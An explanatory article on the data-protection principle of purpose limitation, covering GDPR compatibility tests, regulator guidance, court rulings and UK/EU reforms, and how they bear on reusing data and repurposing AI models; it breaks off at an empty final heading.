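# Purpose limitation in data law and the failures of repurposed AI models

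## What is purpose limitation, and what does it have to do with a model that fails in a new use?

Purpose limitation is a principle of data protection law, which governs what organisations may do with information about people. An organisation must decide why it wants such information before collecting it, and may not later use it in a way that conflicts with that purpose. For example, a clinic that records a patient's phone number to confirm appointments cannot pass the number to a firm that sells mattresses. Lawyers developed the principle in the 1970s and 1980s with government computers in mind. It matters to artificial intelligence because of repurposing, which means using a dataset or a trained model for a purpose other than the one it was made for. Developers often train models on data collected for another reason, and other people then use the finished models for tasks they weren't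 built for. Some of those models fail at the new task. The drafters of purpose limitation never had to consider whether the principle could help people foresee such failures.

### The rule and its vocabulary

The best-known version is in Article 5 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. Personal data must be "collected for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", and whoever holds them may not then use them in a way "incompatible" with those purposes. At the time of collection, "specified" rules out gathering data first and thinking of a reason later, and "explicit" rules out keeping the reason private. The ban on incompatible use applies to everything done with the data afterwards, but it still allows some new purposes. An organisation may take up a new purpose if the people concerned consent, or if it finds the new purpose compatible with the old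 one under the test in Article 6(4). Article 5 also treats further use for scientific research, archives and statistics as compatible, on condition of safeguards.

The regulation's opening chapter, *General provisions*, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The European Commission, the EU's executive body, explains that this includes separate pieces of information that together can identify a particular person. Data with names replaced by codes are still personal if somebody could work back from them to the individual. The law doesn't cover anonymous data, which nobody can any longer reasonably tie to a person, but the Commission says the anonymisation must be irreversible.

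The boundary between personal and anonymous data matters for training because purpose limitation does not apply to developers who use only anonymous records. In November 2025 the Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus reforms, that data should not always count as personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. In October 2026 White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states had rejected this change and kept the existing definition. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position.

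The controller is the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data. Article 5 of the GDPR makes the controller responsible for compliance and requires it to be able to demonstrate that compliance, which in practice means keeping records. Article 9 gives stronger protection to special categories of data, including data about health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. It forbids processing such data unless one of a closed list of exceptions applies, such as explicit consent. A hospital that wants to train a model on its patient records therefore has to find an exception under Article 9 as well as comply with purpose limitation.

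### Where the rule came from

Purpose limitation is as much an American idea as a European one. In the 1970s, US officials drew up the Fair Information Practices, on which all later information privacy law builds, according to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019). Congress seriously applied them only to the federal government, through the Privacy Act of 1974, and to credit reporting. European lawmakers extended them to nearly everyone who handled personal data, including companies.

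International guidance followed on 23 September 1980, when the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, adopted its *Guidelines on the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data*. Under the key paragraph, which the OECD (2013) kept when it revised the guidelines, organisations should specify their purposes no later than the moment of collection. They should limit later use to those purposes or to others "not incompatible" with them, a double negative that the GDPR also uses. Any other use requires the person's consent or the authority of law. Organisations should also specify the new purpose each time the purpose changes. Had data holders done this consistently, every reused dataset would carry a record of its successive uses, which would help anyone auditing a training set today.

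Purpose limitation became constitutional law in West Germany because of a census. The Census Act of 1982 required residents, under threat of a fine, to answer questions about their housing, work, main source of income, commute and religious membership. It also let officials use some of the answers to check and correct the civil registers, and let statistical offices pass individual answers, without names, to ministries and municipalities. The Federal Constitutional Court suspended the census on 13 April 1983, according to the Deutschlandmuseum's *Stop the census! Badge*, and ruled in December.

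In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983), the Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that computers let officials store facts about a person indefinitely, retrieve them in seconds and combine them with other facts into a nearly complete profile. People who cannot tell who knows what about them grow careful, the judges argued, and someone who expects the authorities to record his presence at a demonstration may stay at home. From this they derived a right to "informational self-determination", under which each person decides, in principle, on the disclosure and use of his or her own data. They also reasoned that no fact is insignificant in itself, because a harmless fact can become revealing when linked to others. Nobody can therefore judge how serious a demand for data is without knowing what the state intends to do with the data, so the legislature must specify the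 purpose precisely and prohibit other uses.

On that basis the court voided the three subsections that allowed the comparison with the registers and the transfers to other authorities. It upheld the census questions, subject to extra safeguards, and a provision for passing data to scientists, so the Deutschlandmuseum's description of the judgment as striking down the law is too broad. The government held a modified census in 1987.

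The judges made one large exception, for statistics. A census is useful because planners will consult it on matters that nobody has thought of yet, so a strict purpose limit would undermine it. The court instead required other protections, chiefly strict confidentiality, early anonymisation and the deletion of names and other identifiers. Advocates of large-scale data analysis have since argued for a similar exception for industry. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Biega and Finck, 2021) collects several versions of this argument, including a 2015 claim that innovation can flourish only if companies may process data with no purpose fixed in advance. The German court's exception was narrower, because it dropped the purpose limit only where other rules protected the individual.

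One remark in the judgment concerns accuracy. A census depends on truthful answers, and people who distrust the state's handling of their data may not give them. Limits on use can therefore improve data by encouraging honest answers, but this does not establish whether the data suit a new task.

By 1990 the European Commission feared that diverging national laws would obstruct the internal market, so it proposed a common directive. The EU adopted it in 1995, and it covered most of the public and private sectors. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, legally binding since 2009, gave constitutional rank to the requirement that data be processed for "specified purposes". The GDPR, enforceable since 25 May 2018, mostly refined the directive's rules. But Hoofnagle and colleagues note that few companies had complied with the directive, because its fines were so small. Large firms therefore had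 little financial reason to obey the purpose limitation rule for more than twenty years.

### How a model acquires a second purpose

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. Its developer first collects or obtains data, such as photographs, hospital records or web pages. In training, software adjusts the numbers inside the model, sometimes billions of them, until its outputs match the examples closely enough. The developer usually sets some of the data aside to check the result, a step called validation. Another team may then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset to fit it to a particular task. Developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, train them for no single task and expect others to adapt them. The last stage is deployment, when the model starts to give answers that people act on.

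The purpose can change at two points along this path. One is when a developer reuses existing data for training. Biega and Finck observe that many industrial uses of machine learning depend on such reuse, and they do not regard it as bad in itself. They mention recordings from voice-operated devices, which developers can use to train software that predicts something about the speaker's health. Data protection law clearly applies as long as the recordings are personal data, but a controller may not notice that the purpose has changed. PANELFIT's *Purpose limitation*, part of a set of guidelines from an EU-funded research project, warns that AI systems process data in several stages and that controllers may fail to tell them apart. The guidelines therefore advise developers to treat training, validation and deployment as separate purposes, to fix the purpose at the outset, and to assess it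 again if the system produces unexpected results. This last recommendation is one of the few places where legal guidance connects a model's behaviour to the question of purpose.

The purpose can also change when somebody moves a finished model to a new task. Suppose a company trains a model to rank job applications and licenses it to a university for ranking prospective students. No applicant's file leaves the company's database. The university must comply with the law when it processes the students' data, but the people whose applications shaped the model may never learn of the move, and lawyers and scholars disagree on whether the model itself should stay tied to its first purpose. Fine-tuning can involve both changes at once, since the team adds another dataset with its own history and adapts the model to a task its first developer may not have had in mind.

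### Two kinds of harm

A rights harm occurs when somebody uses data against the people it describes, or in ways they did not expect. According to PANELFIT, holding data about people gives the controller power over them, and purpose limitation allows the controller to use that power only for the purposes it has declared. A performance failure occurs when a model gives wrong answers in its new setting. People discussing AI often confuse the two, but either can happen without the other.

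The planned transfers of German census data would have harmed residents' rights even though the information a municipality received, about who lived where and how they earned their money, might have been correct. The judges objected because residents had been forced to give their answers for statistics and could not control what other offices did with them.

In an invented example of a performance failure alone, a packing plant photographs potatoes on a conveyor belt and trains a model that grades their skins well for supermarkets. A seed company then buys the model to screen out infected seed potatoes, but it passes many that carry a virus, because an infected potato can look clean. The company loses a harvest. Nobody's privacy is harmed, and data protection law does not apply, because a photograph of a potato is not personal data.

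A second hypothetical case, based on the voice recordings that Biega and Finck mention, involves both harms. A firm keeps the commands that customers speak to a device in their kitchens, trains a model on them to detect early signs of depression, and sells the scores to an insurer. The customers wanted to set a timer and did not expect their recordings to be used this way. The scores are also inaccurate, because the model gives worse scores to people with a cold and attributes a sullen teenager's voice to the mother who owns the account. According to Biega and Finck, shared devices and accounts are a known source of such errors, and the consequences of incorrect inferences range from embarrassment to the unfair denial of opportunities.

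Suppose the firm now repairs the model so that it recognises each speaker and is nearly always right about depression. This fixes the performance failure but increases the rights harm, because the insurer now has reliable knowledge of something the customers never chose to reveal. Biega and Finck cite research showing that analysts can infer political convictions, sexual preferences and personality traits from material such as social media activity and film ratings. A person may object to such an inference precisely because it is true. Greater accuracy therefore does not remedy a rights harm, and a regulator who looked only at error rates would miss the harm.

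Purpose limitation was written to protect people's rights, but it could also help prevent performance failures, mainly through the paperwork it requires. To comply, a controller has to write down what the data were for, keep the record up to date and consider any new purpose before adopting it; PANELFIT's checklist has an item for each of these. A note reading "photographs for grading potato skins" would have given the seed company a reason to test the model on infected tubers before relying on it, but the law did not require one because photographs of potatoes are not personal data. The GDPR's accuracy principle also requires controllers to correct or erase data that are inaccurate "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed". The drafters thus recognised that an entry can be good enough for one use and misleading for another, although the duty concerns individual records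 and not the behaviour of a model trained on millions of them.

Biega and Finck argue that purpose limitation, together with the related duty to collect no more data than necessary, may make AI systems more robust by reducing noise in the data. Their evidence mostly concerns the quantity of data. They cite a 2008 study by Krause and Horvitz in which additional facts about users brought diminishing improvements to personalised search, and they point to standard techniques that discard unhelpful data and sometimes improve the model. This is good evidence that a system can do its original job with less data, but it is little help in judging whether a check on purposes would reveal that the system cannot do a different job.

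The way purpose limitation works also gives reason to doubt that it would prevent these failures. It covers only personal data and is lenient toward research. A new use can also be legally compatible with the original purpose, and surprise nobody, while the model gives wrong answers. The rule's usefulness therefore depends largely on how often a conflict between stated purposes coincides with a mismatch between the training data and the new task, and on whether a person checking for the conflict would have noticed the mismatch in time.

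## How does the law decide whether a new use of data is allowed?

Under the GDPR, a controller that wants to put personal data to a new use has to work through several questions, and some answers end the inquiry early. In a hypothetical case, a water company records calls to its billing line and tells callers in a message that it keeps the recordings for six months to settle billing disputes. The company later considers two new uses for the recordings. It could train a speech recogniser to route callers to the right desk based on what they say. Or it could train a model to estimate from customers' voices how likely they are to miss payments, and sell the resulting credit scores to lenders.

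### Was the purpose specific, and is the new one different?

The controller starts from the purpose it stated when it collected the data. The fullest official guidance on this step is *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), by the Article 29 Working Party, the EU's advisory body on data protection under the 1995 directive. The GDPR kept the directive's wording on purposes almost unchanged, so the opinion is still useful. Under the opinion, a stated purpose must be detailed enough to show which uses it covers and which it doesn't. "Marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research" are usually too vague. The detail required depends on the setting. A shop that serves a small town can give less than a retailer that sells across Europe and uses complex analytics to personalise its offers.

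The water company's message is specific enough. Had it told callers that it records them "for training purposes", the phrase would have been too vague, and most callers would have thought it meant staff training. Vague wording gives a controller no extra freedom. According to the Article 29 Working Party, regulators should in that case reconstruct the actual purpose from the facts and from what people could reasonably have expected. They would have to do the same for an old dataset whose owner never wrote a purpose down.

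The controller then compares the new use with the old purpose. The leading case is *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), in which the EU's Court of Justice answered questions from a Budapest court. After a server failure in April 2018, Digi, a large Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database to find and correct the errors, then forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019 an "ethical hacker" accessed data on about 322,000 people through Digi's systems and told the company. The Hungarian data protection authority fined Digi 100 million forints, around €248,000.

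Digi argued that the test database served the same purpose as the original one, because it kept subscribers' data available until the errors were fixed. The authority replied that testing was a separate purpose. The judges held that any operation after collection, including a plain copy, is "further processing", but that compatibility has to be assessed only if the purposes differ. They told the Budapest court to judge the copy by the purpose of testing and correcting errors. They also saw a specific link between that purpose and the subscription contracts, since such errors can disrupt the service that customers pay for. Purpose limitation therefore did not prohibit the copy, provided that the Budapest court confirmed the facts. The problem for Digi was storage limitation, a related rule under which a controller may keep identifiable data only as long as its purpose requires. The judges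 treated Digi's plea of oversight as irrelevant.

Neither of the water company's ideas relates to settling a dispute, so both count as new purposes. Storage limitation also applies to any copy the company makes for training.

### Consent or a statute

Article 6(4) of the GDPR lets a controller skip the compatibility test in two situations, one of which is when the people concerned consent to the new use. The Article 29 Working Party considered consent in two invented cases. In the first, a tour operator wants to advertise with intimate photographs from a mountain trek, asks each guest to sign a short, clear form, and publishes only the pictures of those who agree. The Working Party accepted this. In the second, a photo-sharing site that promised users control over who sees their pictures emails them a new policy, gives them 30 days to remove their photos, and treats anyone who doesn't as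 having agreed to any use. The Working Party thought this unlikely to be enough. It was applying the earlier directive, under which it weighed consent as one safeguard among others, whereas the GDPR makes consent a separate route.

The other situation is that an EU or national law provides for the new use. The law must be a necessary and proportionate way to protect one of a list of public interests. A general clause in a statute is not enough. The Article 29 Working Party wanted such a law to specify at least the kinds of data, the purposes, the people who may handle the data and the safeguards against arbitrary use. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, Judgment of 2 March 2023, C-268/21, Norra Stockholm Bygg* describes a Swedish civil dispute over whether a party had to produce an electronic staff register compiled for tax control. The CJEU assessed that change of purpose under Article 6(3) and (4).

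The water company could ask its callers for consent to use their data to train the speech recogniser, and some might agree. Without consent or a statute that permits the new use, the company must test whether that use is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data.

### The five factors

Article 6(4) of the GDPR requires the controller to consider, among other things, any link between the old and new purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for the people concerned, and the safeguards. The Article 29 Working Party had urged lawmakers to adopt such a list, and the GDPR's version is close to its own, except that the Working Party had treated the nature of the data and the impact on people as one factor. It also thought that some cases needed more analysis than others. A shop that delivers a weekly box of vegetables needs no analysis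 to reuse the customer's address each week. It needs some before it emails the customer discounts on its dairy products. If it secretly gives bigger discounts to people who browse on Windows than to people with Apple computers, hardly any analysis is necessary, because a reasonable person would object at once.

The regulation doesn't assign weights to the factors or set a passing score. In the advisers' view, strength on one factor can make up for weakness on another. *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, from the law firm Bird & Bird, includes a looser reading, under which meeting a single factor may be enough. That reading is hard to reconcile with *Digi*, where the judges considered the link between the purposes, the subscribers' expectations, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences and the safeguards. Funta and Kohlenz (2026), writing on machine learning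 and the GDPR, also consider the conditions for a change of purpose narrow.

The court in *Digi* looked for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the original purpose and the new one. The speech recogniser has such a link because it would run on the same phone line and help customers with the same bills. The link is weaker than the one Digi's repairs had, because the phone line works without the recogniser. The credit score and a billing dispute both concern money, but the score does not help settle the dispute. The Article 29 Working Party makes a similar distinction in an example about smart meters. An electricity network may analyse meter readings, with safeguards, to catch people who tamper with their meters, since this follows from charging for electricity. Passing the readings to the police to find indoor cannabis farms is incompatible with the original purpose,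 and only a special law could permit it.

To assess context, the controller asks what a reasonable person in the caller's position would expect. It also considers the balance of power, which favours the water company because customers usually can't change supplier. Callers might be mildly surprised to learn that their complaints had been used to train a speech recognition model, but they would not expect a lender to receive an assessment of their voices. The Article 29 Working Party compared two businesses that profile their customers. A department store secretly predicts from loyalty-card purchases which customers are pregnant, while a garden chain openly explains how it times its lawnmower offers. The Working Party found strong signs that the store's use of the data was incompatible with the purpose it was collected for, and far less to worry about in the garden chain's.

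The nature of the data does little to distinguish the two projects, because both use the same recordings. Callers give names and account numbers, and some explain that they fell behind because they were ill, which is health data. Both projects therefore call for caution, and the company would need an exception under Article 9 to use the passages about health or would have to cut them out.

Whether a new use is allowed depends partly on its consequences for the people the data describes. If a speech recogniser misunderstands a caller, the caller has to repeat a sentence or wait for a person, whereas a caller with a poor voice score may lose a mortgage and never find out why. The relevant consequences include possible decisions by third parties and the distress of losing control over one's own information.

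*Safeguards.* For the recogniser, the company could remove names and numbers, use a limited sample, restrict access to the training team, and let callers opt out. It could also guarantee that nobody uses the recordings to make decisions about individual callers, which the Article 29 Working Party called "functional separation". The Working Party gave the example of a phone company that anonymises location data so that a transport department can see on which roads people speed. The water company can't promise this separation if it scores the customers whose calls it recorded, because a score is a judgment about an individual. The Working Party thought opt-in consent would almost always be necessary when an organisation wants to analyse or predict individual customers' behaviour and act on the result.

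The speech recogniser is probably compatible if the company adopts the safeguards, but the credit score is not. A regulator might still object to the recogniser, since people can reasonably disagree about how closely its purpose is linked to the original one.

### Accuracy is not on the list

None of the factors covers the model's accuracy. If few of the recorded callers had a strong regional accent, the recogniser will make mistakes with people who do, and the company could complete the assessment conscientiously without noticing. The credit score could also predict missed payments almost perfectly and still fail the assessment.

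Accuracy enters the assessment indirectly. Frequent errors make the consequences worse, so a careful assessor might ask about them when considering consequences. In the smart-meter example, the Article 29 Working Party counted fair procedures for correcting wrong results among the safeguards. It also held that the duty to keep data accurate applies again for each new purpose. But the company's archive may be a poor sample of the people who will call next year, even if every recording is a faithful record of what a caller said.

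The factor on consequences also has a gap, because it refers to data subjects, the people whose data the controller reuses. A company could train the score on recordings of old callers and apply it only to strangers. The strangers would bear most of the harm, yet an assessment of reusing the old recordings would not consider them. The company would need separate grounds for using the strangers' own data, but the compatibility test for the recordings would not cover that question.

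### The legal basis

A compatible purpose does not by itself make a use lawful, because all processing of personal data also needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6(1): consent, a contract, a legal obligation, somebody's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interests that the person's own interests do not override. The European Commission's first draft of the GDPR would have let a controller process data for an incompatible purpose if it had a new basis from that list, other than legitimate interests. The Article 29 Working Party objected that this would make the compatibility rule meaningless, since a controller can nearly always find some basis, and asked for the paragraph to be deleted. The adopted text allows processing for an incompatible purpose only on the basis of consent or statute.

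Recital 50, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, causes some confusion by stating that a compatible use needs no legal basis "separate from that which allowed the collection". Regulators read this cautiously. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, advises AI developers in *Ensuring the lawfulness of the data processing* (2024) that they must always identify a valid basis, even for a compatible use, and must inform the people concerned. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office changed its position in October 2022, according to its *Principle (b): Purpose limitation*, and now expects controllers to consider whether a changed purpose needs a new basis. If the water company recorded its calls on the basis of legitimate interests, it should weigh those interests again for the speech recogniser and tell customers what it is doing.

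### Who has to run the test

The controller that collected the data must carry out the test if it wants to use them for another purpose. The CNIL adds that no test is necessary for purposes, even minor ones, that the controller foresaw and announced when it collected the data. The water company could therefore have avoided the test by mentioning its recogniser in the recorded message, but it would still have needed a legal basis.

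Publishing data or passing them to someone else for another purpose also counts as a new use by the original controller. The water company would have to assess whether selling its recordings to a speech-technology firm is compatible with the original purpose of settling billing disputes.

The firm that receives the recordings has a lighter duty. It needs a legal basis and must inform people and respect their rights. Beyond that, the CNIL mainly asks it not to reuse data whose creation or transfer was manifestly unlawful. The firm should check that the description states the source, that the data don't obviously come from a crime such as a leak, that no authority has ordered their deletion, and that the conditions of collection are documented well enough to leave no clear doubt. Sensitive data need further checks. A firm that ignores obvious illegality may commit the French criminal offence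 of concealment, but minor faults by the original collector do not automatically make the reuse unlawful. The same checks apply to datasets that anyone can download.

This division of labour is practical, because a developer who downloads a public dataset can't interview the people in it. But the seller compares purposes at the time of sale, perhaps with only a rough idea of what the buyer will build, while the buyer, who knows what it will build, has no duty to compare its project with the reason the data was first collected. The CNIL recommends that the two sign a contract stating the source of the data, the context of collection, the legal basis and what people were told. Such a contract would give a developer some warning that the recordings contain only quarrels about water bills, but the GDPR does not explicitly require one.

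### The research presumption

Because of the presumption for scientific research in Article 5(1)(b), a controller that reuses data for research does not run the five-factor test. The definition of research is therefore very important, but the GDPR doesn't give a precise one. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, proposed criteria in its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). It adopted this version for public consultation on 15 April 2026, so the final wording may differ.

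The draft has six factors:

1. The researchers work methodically and systematically, for example from a research plan.
2. They follow the ethical standards of their field.
3. They aim at verifiable results, open to criticism, and share them.
4. They work independently and have suitable qualifications or qualified supervision.
5. They aim to add to society's general knowledge and wellbeing, though they may also want to make money.
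6. The work could contribute to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways.

A project that meets all six is presumed to be research. A project that misses some may still qualify, but the controller must justify the claim.

The EDPB illustrates this with an imaginary start-up that wants to study bias in generative AI models. It applies to a foundation that funds only projects with established methods, ethical review and public results. It works with a university faculty that specialises in robotics and AI, the university's ethics board reviews the plan, and the partners publish a peer-reviewed paper. The EDPB counts this as research even if the start-up later profits from the findings. In another example, a retail company analyses its online sales to learn which groups of customers buy what and how often they come back. This does not count as research, because marketing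 staff do the work, nobody outside sees or reviews the results, and the only aim is a better marketing strategy. The two companies might use similar statistical methods, but they differ in how they organise the work and what it is for.

The water company's in-house recogniser looks more like the retailer's project. It might qualify for the research presumption if the company worked with a university and published a study of how well machines understand regional accents. But the presumption covers only reuse for research, so a controller that later wants to use research data for another purpose must run the compatibility test. Research and other uses can be hard to tell apart. In another of the EDPB's examples, an institute collects social media posts to study a dialect and then reuses them to build a spelling app for the dialect's speakers. The presumption covers the app because the institute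 means to study how its users' writing improves.

The presumption does not remove the controller's other duties. According to the EDPB, a controller can often rely on its original legal basis, but often not if that basis was consent or a legal obligation, because the consent or obligation may not cover the new project. Sensitive data still need an exception under Article 9, and national law may add conditions for health data, such as a permit in some systems. The CNIL also says the controller must not use the data to make decisions about the people concerned. It rejects the argument that machine learning is a "statistical purpose", which would get the same presumption. A statistical purpose ends with producing aggregate figures, whereas a developer uses statistical techniques to train a model.

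Of the criteria in this part of the law, the requirement of verifiable results is the closest to a check on whether something works. But it applies to the research project, and a carefully tested model can still fail when somebody uses it elsewhere.

### The United Kingdom's Article 8A

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but section 71 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* removed Article 6(4) from the UK version and inserted a new Article 8A. The change took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the commencement table in Magrath's *Data Use and Access Act 2025*.

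The British text keeps the five factors with one small change. It refers to "the nature of the processing", where the EU text refers to the nature of the personal data. This could matter to the water company, because its two projects use the same recordings but do very different things with them.

The new article also has a longer list of purposes that count as compatible without an assessment. These include uses to which the person consents, research and statistics with safeguards, work done to comply with the data protection principles, and the conditions in a new Annex 2. According to the ICO's *What are the annex 2 compatibility conditions?*, a controller may rely on an Annex 2 condition if the processing is necessary and proportionate for the purpose. A minister can extend the annex by regulations that Parliament approves. The British test for research is looser than the EDPB's six factors.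 Under the government's explanatory notes to the *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025*, research qualifies if it can reasonably be described as scientific, whether or not it is commercial.

The rules are stricter if the controller originally relied on consent. It must normally ask for consent again, and it cannot rely on the research presumption. The Act also makes clear that a compatible purpose is not enough on its own to make processing lawful.

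Another change affects datasets that pass between organisations. The British rule now compares a new use with the purpose for which "the controller collected the data", whether the controller got the data from the person or from somebody else. On a plain reading, a speech-technology firm that buys the water company's recordings must compare its later projects with its own reason for buying them. On that reading, what callers heard in the recorded message matters only to the water company's decision to sell.

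## Can "training a general-purpose model" count as a purpose?

The compatibility test compares two purposes, and the water company could name both. It recorded calls to settle billing disputes and later wanted to use them for a speech recogniser. The developer of a large language model can't name its purposes so easily. One model may draft contracts for a law firm, answer a bakery's emails and correct a teenager's French, and customers think of many such uses only after training. If "training a general-purpose model" is specific enough to count as a purpose, the test would rule out almost nothing. If the developer must list every use beforehand, nobody could lawfully train such a model on personal data.

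It is also difficult to decide whose original purpose training should be compared with. Developers get much of their training text by web scraping, using software to copy public web pages in bulk. Suppose a beekeeper writes on a hobby forum that a sting put her in hospital. She wants to warn other beekeepers, and the forum's operator stores the post so that members can read it. A developer who copies the post wants it for training from the start, so the developer has no earlier purpose of its own to compare. Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which were open for comment until 30 October, the scraper and a developer who obtains the scraped data are normally each responsible for their own processing.

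The beekeeper's reason for posting matters to the legal basis for scraping. Private developers who scrape usually rely on legitimate interests, which they must weigh against hers. The EDPB counts her reasonable expectations in that balance. She could expect a developer to use her posts if the forum is open to everyone and warns members about scraping, but not if it blocks scrapers and tells members that it doesn't allow AI training on their posts. The context of collection therefore matters for scraped data, but only as one consideration among several. On purpose limitation itself, the draft restates the rule and refers readers to the Board's 2024 opinion on AI models.

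### How a developer might describe the purpose

The UK regulator's *Generative AI second call for evidence*, published in February 2024, treats collecting web data, developing a model and building an application on it as separate purposes, even if one company does all three. The ICO reasons that a developer who merges the stages can't judge whether it needs particular data for a given stage, or whether it has told people what it is doing. A developer who trains a second model on the same data must also check that the new model fits the purpose for which it collected the data, paying particular attention to what people could reasonably expect when the processing began. The ICO thought this might be easier for a company that deals directly with the people concerned, and that others could use publicity campaigns and safeguards such as anonymisation.

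The ICO did not ban broad purposes, but it warned that a developer who states only that it is "developing a generative AI model" will probably struggle to show why it needs particular types of personal data, or how its interests outweigh other people's. A stated purpose has to be clear to the developer, the people in the training data, the people whose data the finished system handles, and the regulator. The ICO accepted that purposes are harder to define early on, but it asked developers to consider, before they start, what kinds of deployment could result and what functions the model will have.

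The CNIL's guidance on defining a purpose is more specific about what a description must include. The developer of a general-purpose system has to name the type of system and the functions it could technically perform. For example, "a large language model that can answer questions, write letters and code, translate, summarise and classify text" would be sufficient, but "developing a generative AI" would not, because it leaves out the capabilities. The CNIL also recommends that developers state which foreseeable capabilities carry the most risk, which functions they have excluded by design, and the conditions under which others may use the system. If the developer already knows the end use, the CNIL treats development and deployment as serving a single purpose, whereas the ICO treats them as having separate purposes.

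The EDPB's draft distinguishes the purpose of processing from the "interest" behind it. To describe the interest when nobody has yet decided how a general-purpose model will be used, the EDPB recommends stating the objective of developing the model, including whether it is commercial, public or scientific, and whether it is internal or external to the organisation. The beekeeper would learn very little from a description such as "a commercial product for outside customers".

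The CNIL's list of capabilities is the most useful of these descriptions for finding out where a model will fail, because each function on it can be tested. But the functions are very general. If a hospital uses the model to summarise discharge letters, that use falls under "summarise" and passes the purpose check, even if the developer only tried the model on news articles. A list of excluded functions would be more informative to the hospital, if it ruled out summarising medical text.

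### The case for a later test, and the case against

According to the ICO's *Purpose limitation in the generative AI lifecycle*, the ICO received 46 responses, 16 through an online survey and 30 by email. The creative industries sent 14, trade or membership bodies eight and the research sector six. Only one respondent identified as a member of the public. The ICO reports that 12 respondents, or 75%, agreed with its overall analysis. That percentage matches the 16 survey replies, not all 46 responses, so it does not measure the views of those who responded by email.

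Developers and some law firms argued that the uses of generative AI are too open-ended for anyone to state an explicit purpose at the development stage. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, would apply purpose limitation only at fine-tuning or deployment. Most respondents agreed that fine-tuning fits the principle better, because it has a more specific purpose and involves less data. Some financial firms that use other companies' models worried that a purpose fixed during development would restrict their later uses. Technology trade bodies added that development and deployment form a cycle, since a developer may keep training a model already in use.

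But a rule that started at fine-tuning would miss most of the data. A firm that adapts a model to answer insurance queries would have to state a purpose for the few thousand customer letters it might add, but nobody would ever have to state one for the first developer's much larger dataset, which included the beekeeper's post.

Civil society groups and the creative industries made the opposite complaint, that "developing a model" is too broad unless the developer also clarifies the uses. Creative workers added that people do not expect companies to take their work, and the personal data in it, without permission, payment or acknowledgment. Some civil society respondents went further and argued that nobody can define an explicit and specific purpose at the time of training. If they are right, developers cannot lawfully train general-purpose models on personal data at all, however they word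 the purpose, but the ICO did not accept that conclusion.

Companies that deploy generative AI wanted developers to explain their models' foreseeable uses, capabilities and limitations. This request was the one in the consultation most relevant to preventing failures. Trade bodies objected that detailed purposes could reveal product plans to competitors.

The ICO kept its position. Respondents of all kinds asked for examples of a sufficiently specific training purpose, and it promised to consider this for its next guidance on AI. In October 2026 the regulator, now the Information Commission, published expectations for developers of generative models. Jameson's *Mind the gap* lists five topics they cover, none of which is purpose limitation: transparency, lawful basis, people's rights, models and personal data, and special category data.

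### The Cologne decision on Meta

Meta announced that from 27 May 2025 it would train AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU unless they objected. The consumer association of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent injunction to stop this. The court refused on 23 May 2025 after a summary examination, as is usual in urgent cases.

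Here there was an original purpose to compare with AI training, because Meta had collected the posts itself to run social networks. The judges' main reasoning, however, concerned legitimate interests. They accepted that training AI was a legitimate aim and found no equally effective, less intrusive way to achieve it, since training needs very large amounts of data that nobody can reliably anonymise in full. They held that Meta's interests outweighed those of its users. Meta planned to use only posts that were already public and that search engines could find. It had informed users and would remove identifiers such as names and email addresses, and users could object or make their posts private.

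The judges acknowledged that the posts would include sensitive data and data about third parties and children, but they thought Meta's measures reduced the intrusion enough. They also rejected an argument under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms combine data from different services, because Meta was not combining one person's data from Facebook and Instagram.

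Several facts that persuaded the judges, such as the public setting of the posts, the notice and the safeguards, would also count under the five factors of the compatibility test. The developer's need for data is not one of those factors, but it weighs in the developer's favour in a balance of interests. The judges did not require Meta to say what people would do with its models. The decision suggests that "training AI" is a sufficient purpose, at least in summary proceedings before one regional court, though other courts could disagree.

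### What the Commission proposed in November 2025

The European Commission then proposed legislation to settle the question. Its Digital Omnibus, published on 19 November 2025, would make several changes to the GDPR, three of which matter for training.

A new Article 88c would let controllers rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems and models, unless the interests of the people concerned override theirs. Controllers would have to adopt safeguards and give people an unconditional right to object.

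A new definition of scientific research would cover work that supports innovation, "such as technological development and demonstration". The work would have to add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways, aim to increase society's knowledge and wellbeing, and follow the ethical standards of its field. It could also serve a commercial interest.

An amendment to Article 5(1)(b), the purpose limitation rule, would count further use for research as compatible regardless of the conditions in Article 6(4).

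Article 88c would leave most of the compatibility test in place. It deals with the legal basis, and under the present GDPR a controller needs both a legal basis and a compatible purpose. The water company could cite Article 88c for its speech recogniser but would still have to assess whether training it is compatible with settling billing disputes.

The research provisions could limit the test further, because a controller whose project counts as research doesn't have to apply it. The Commission's definition of research leaves out three of the six factors in the EDPB's draft guidelines: methodical work, verifiable results open to criticism, and independent, qualified researchers. The water company might argue that its recogniser is technological development that applies existing knowledge in a novel way. It would still have to show that it aimed to improve society's wellbeing and not only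 to shorten its phone queues.

### The regulators and the Parliament

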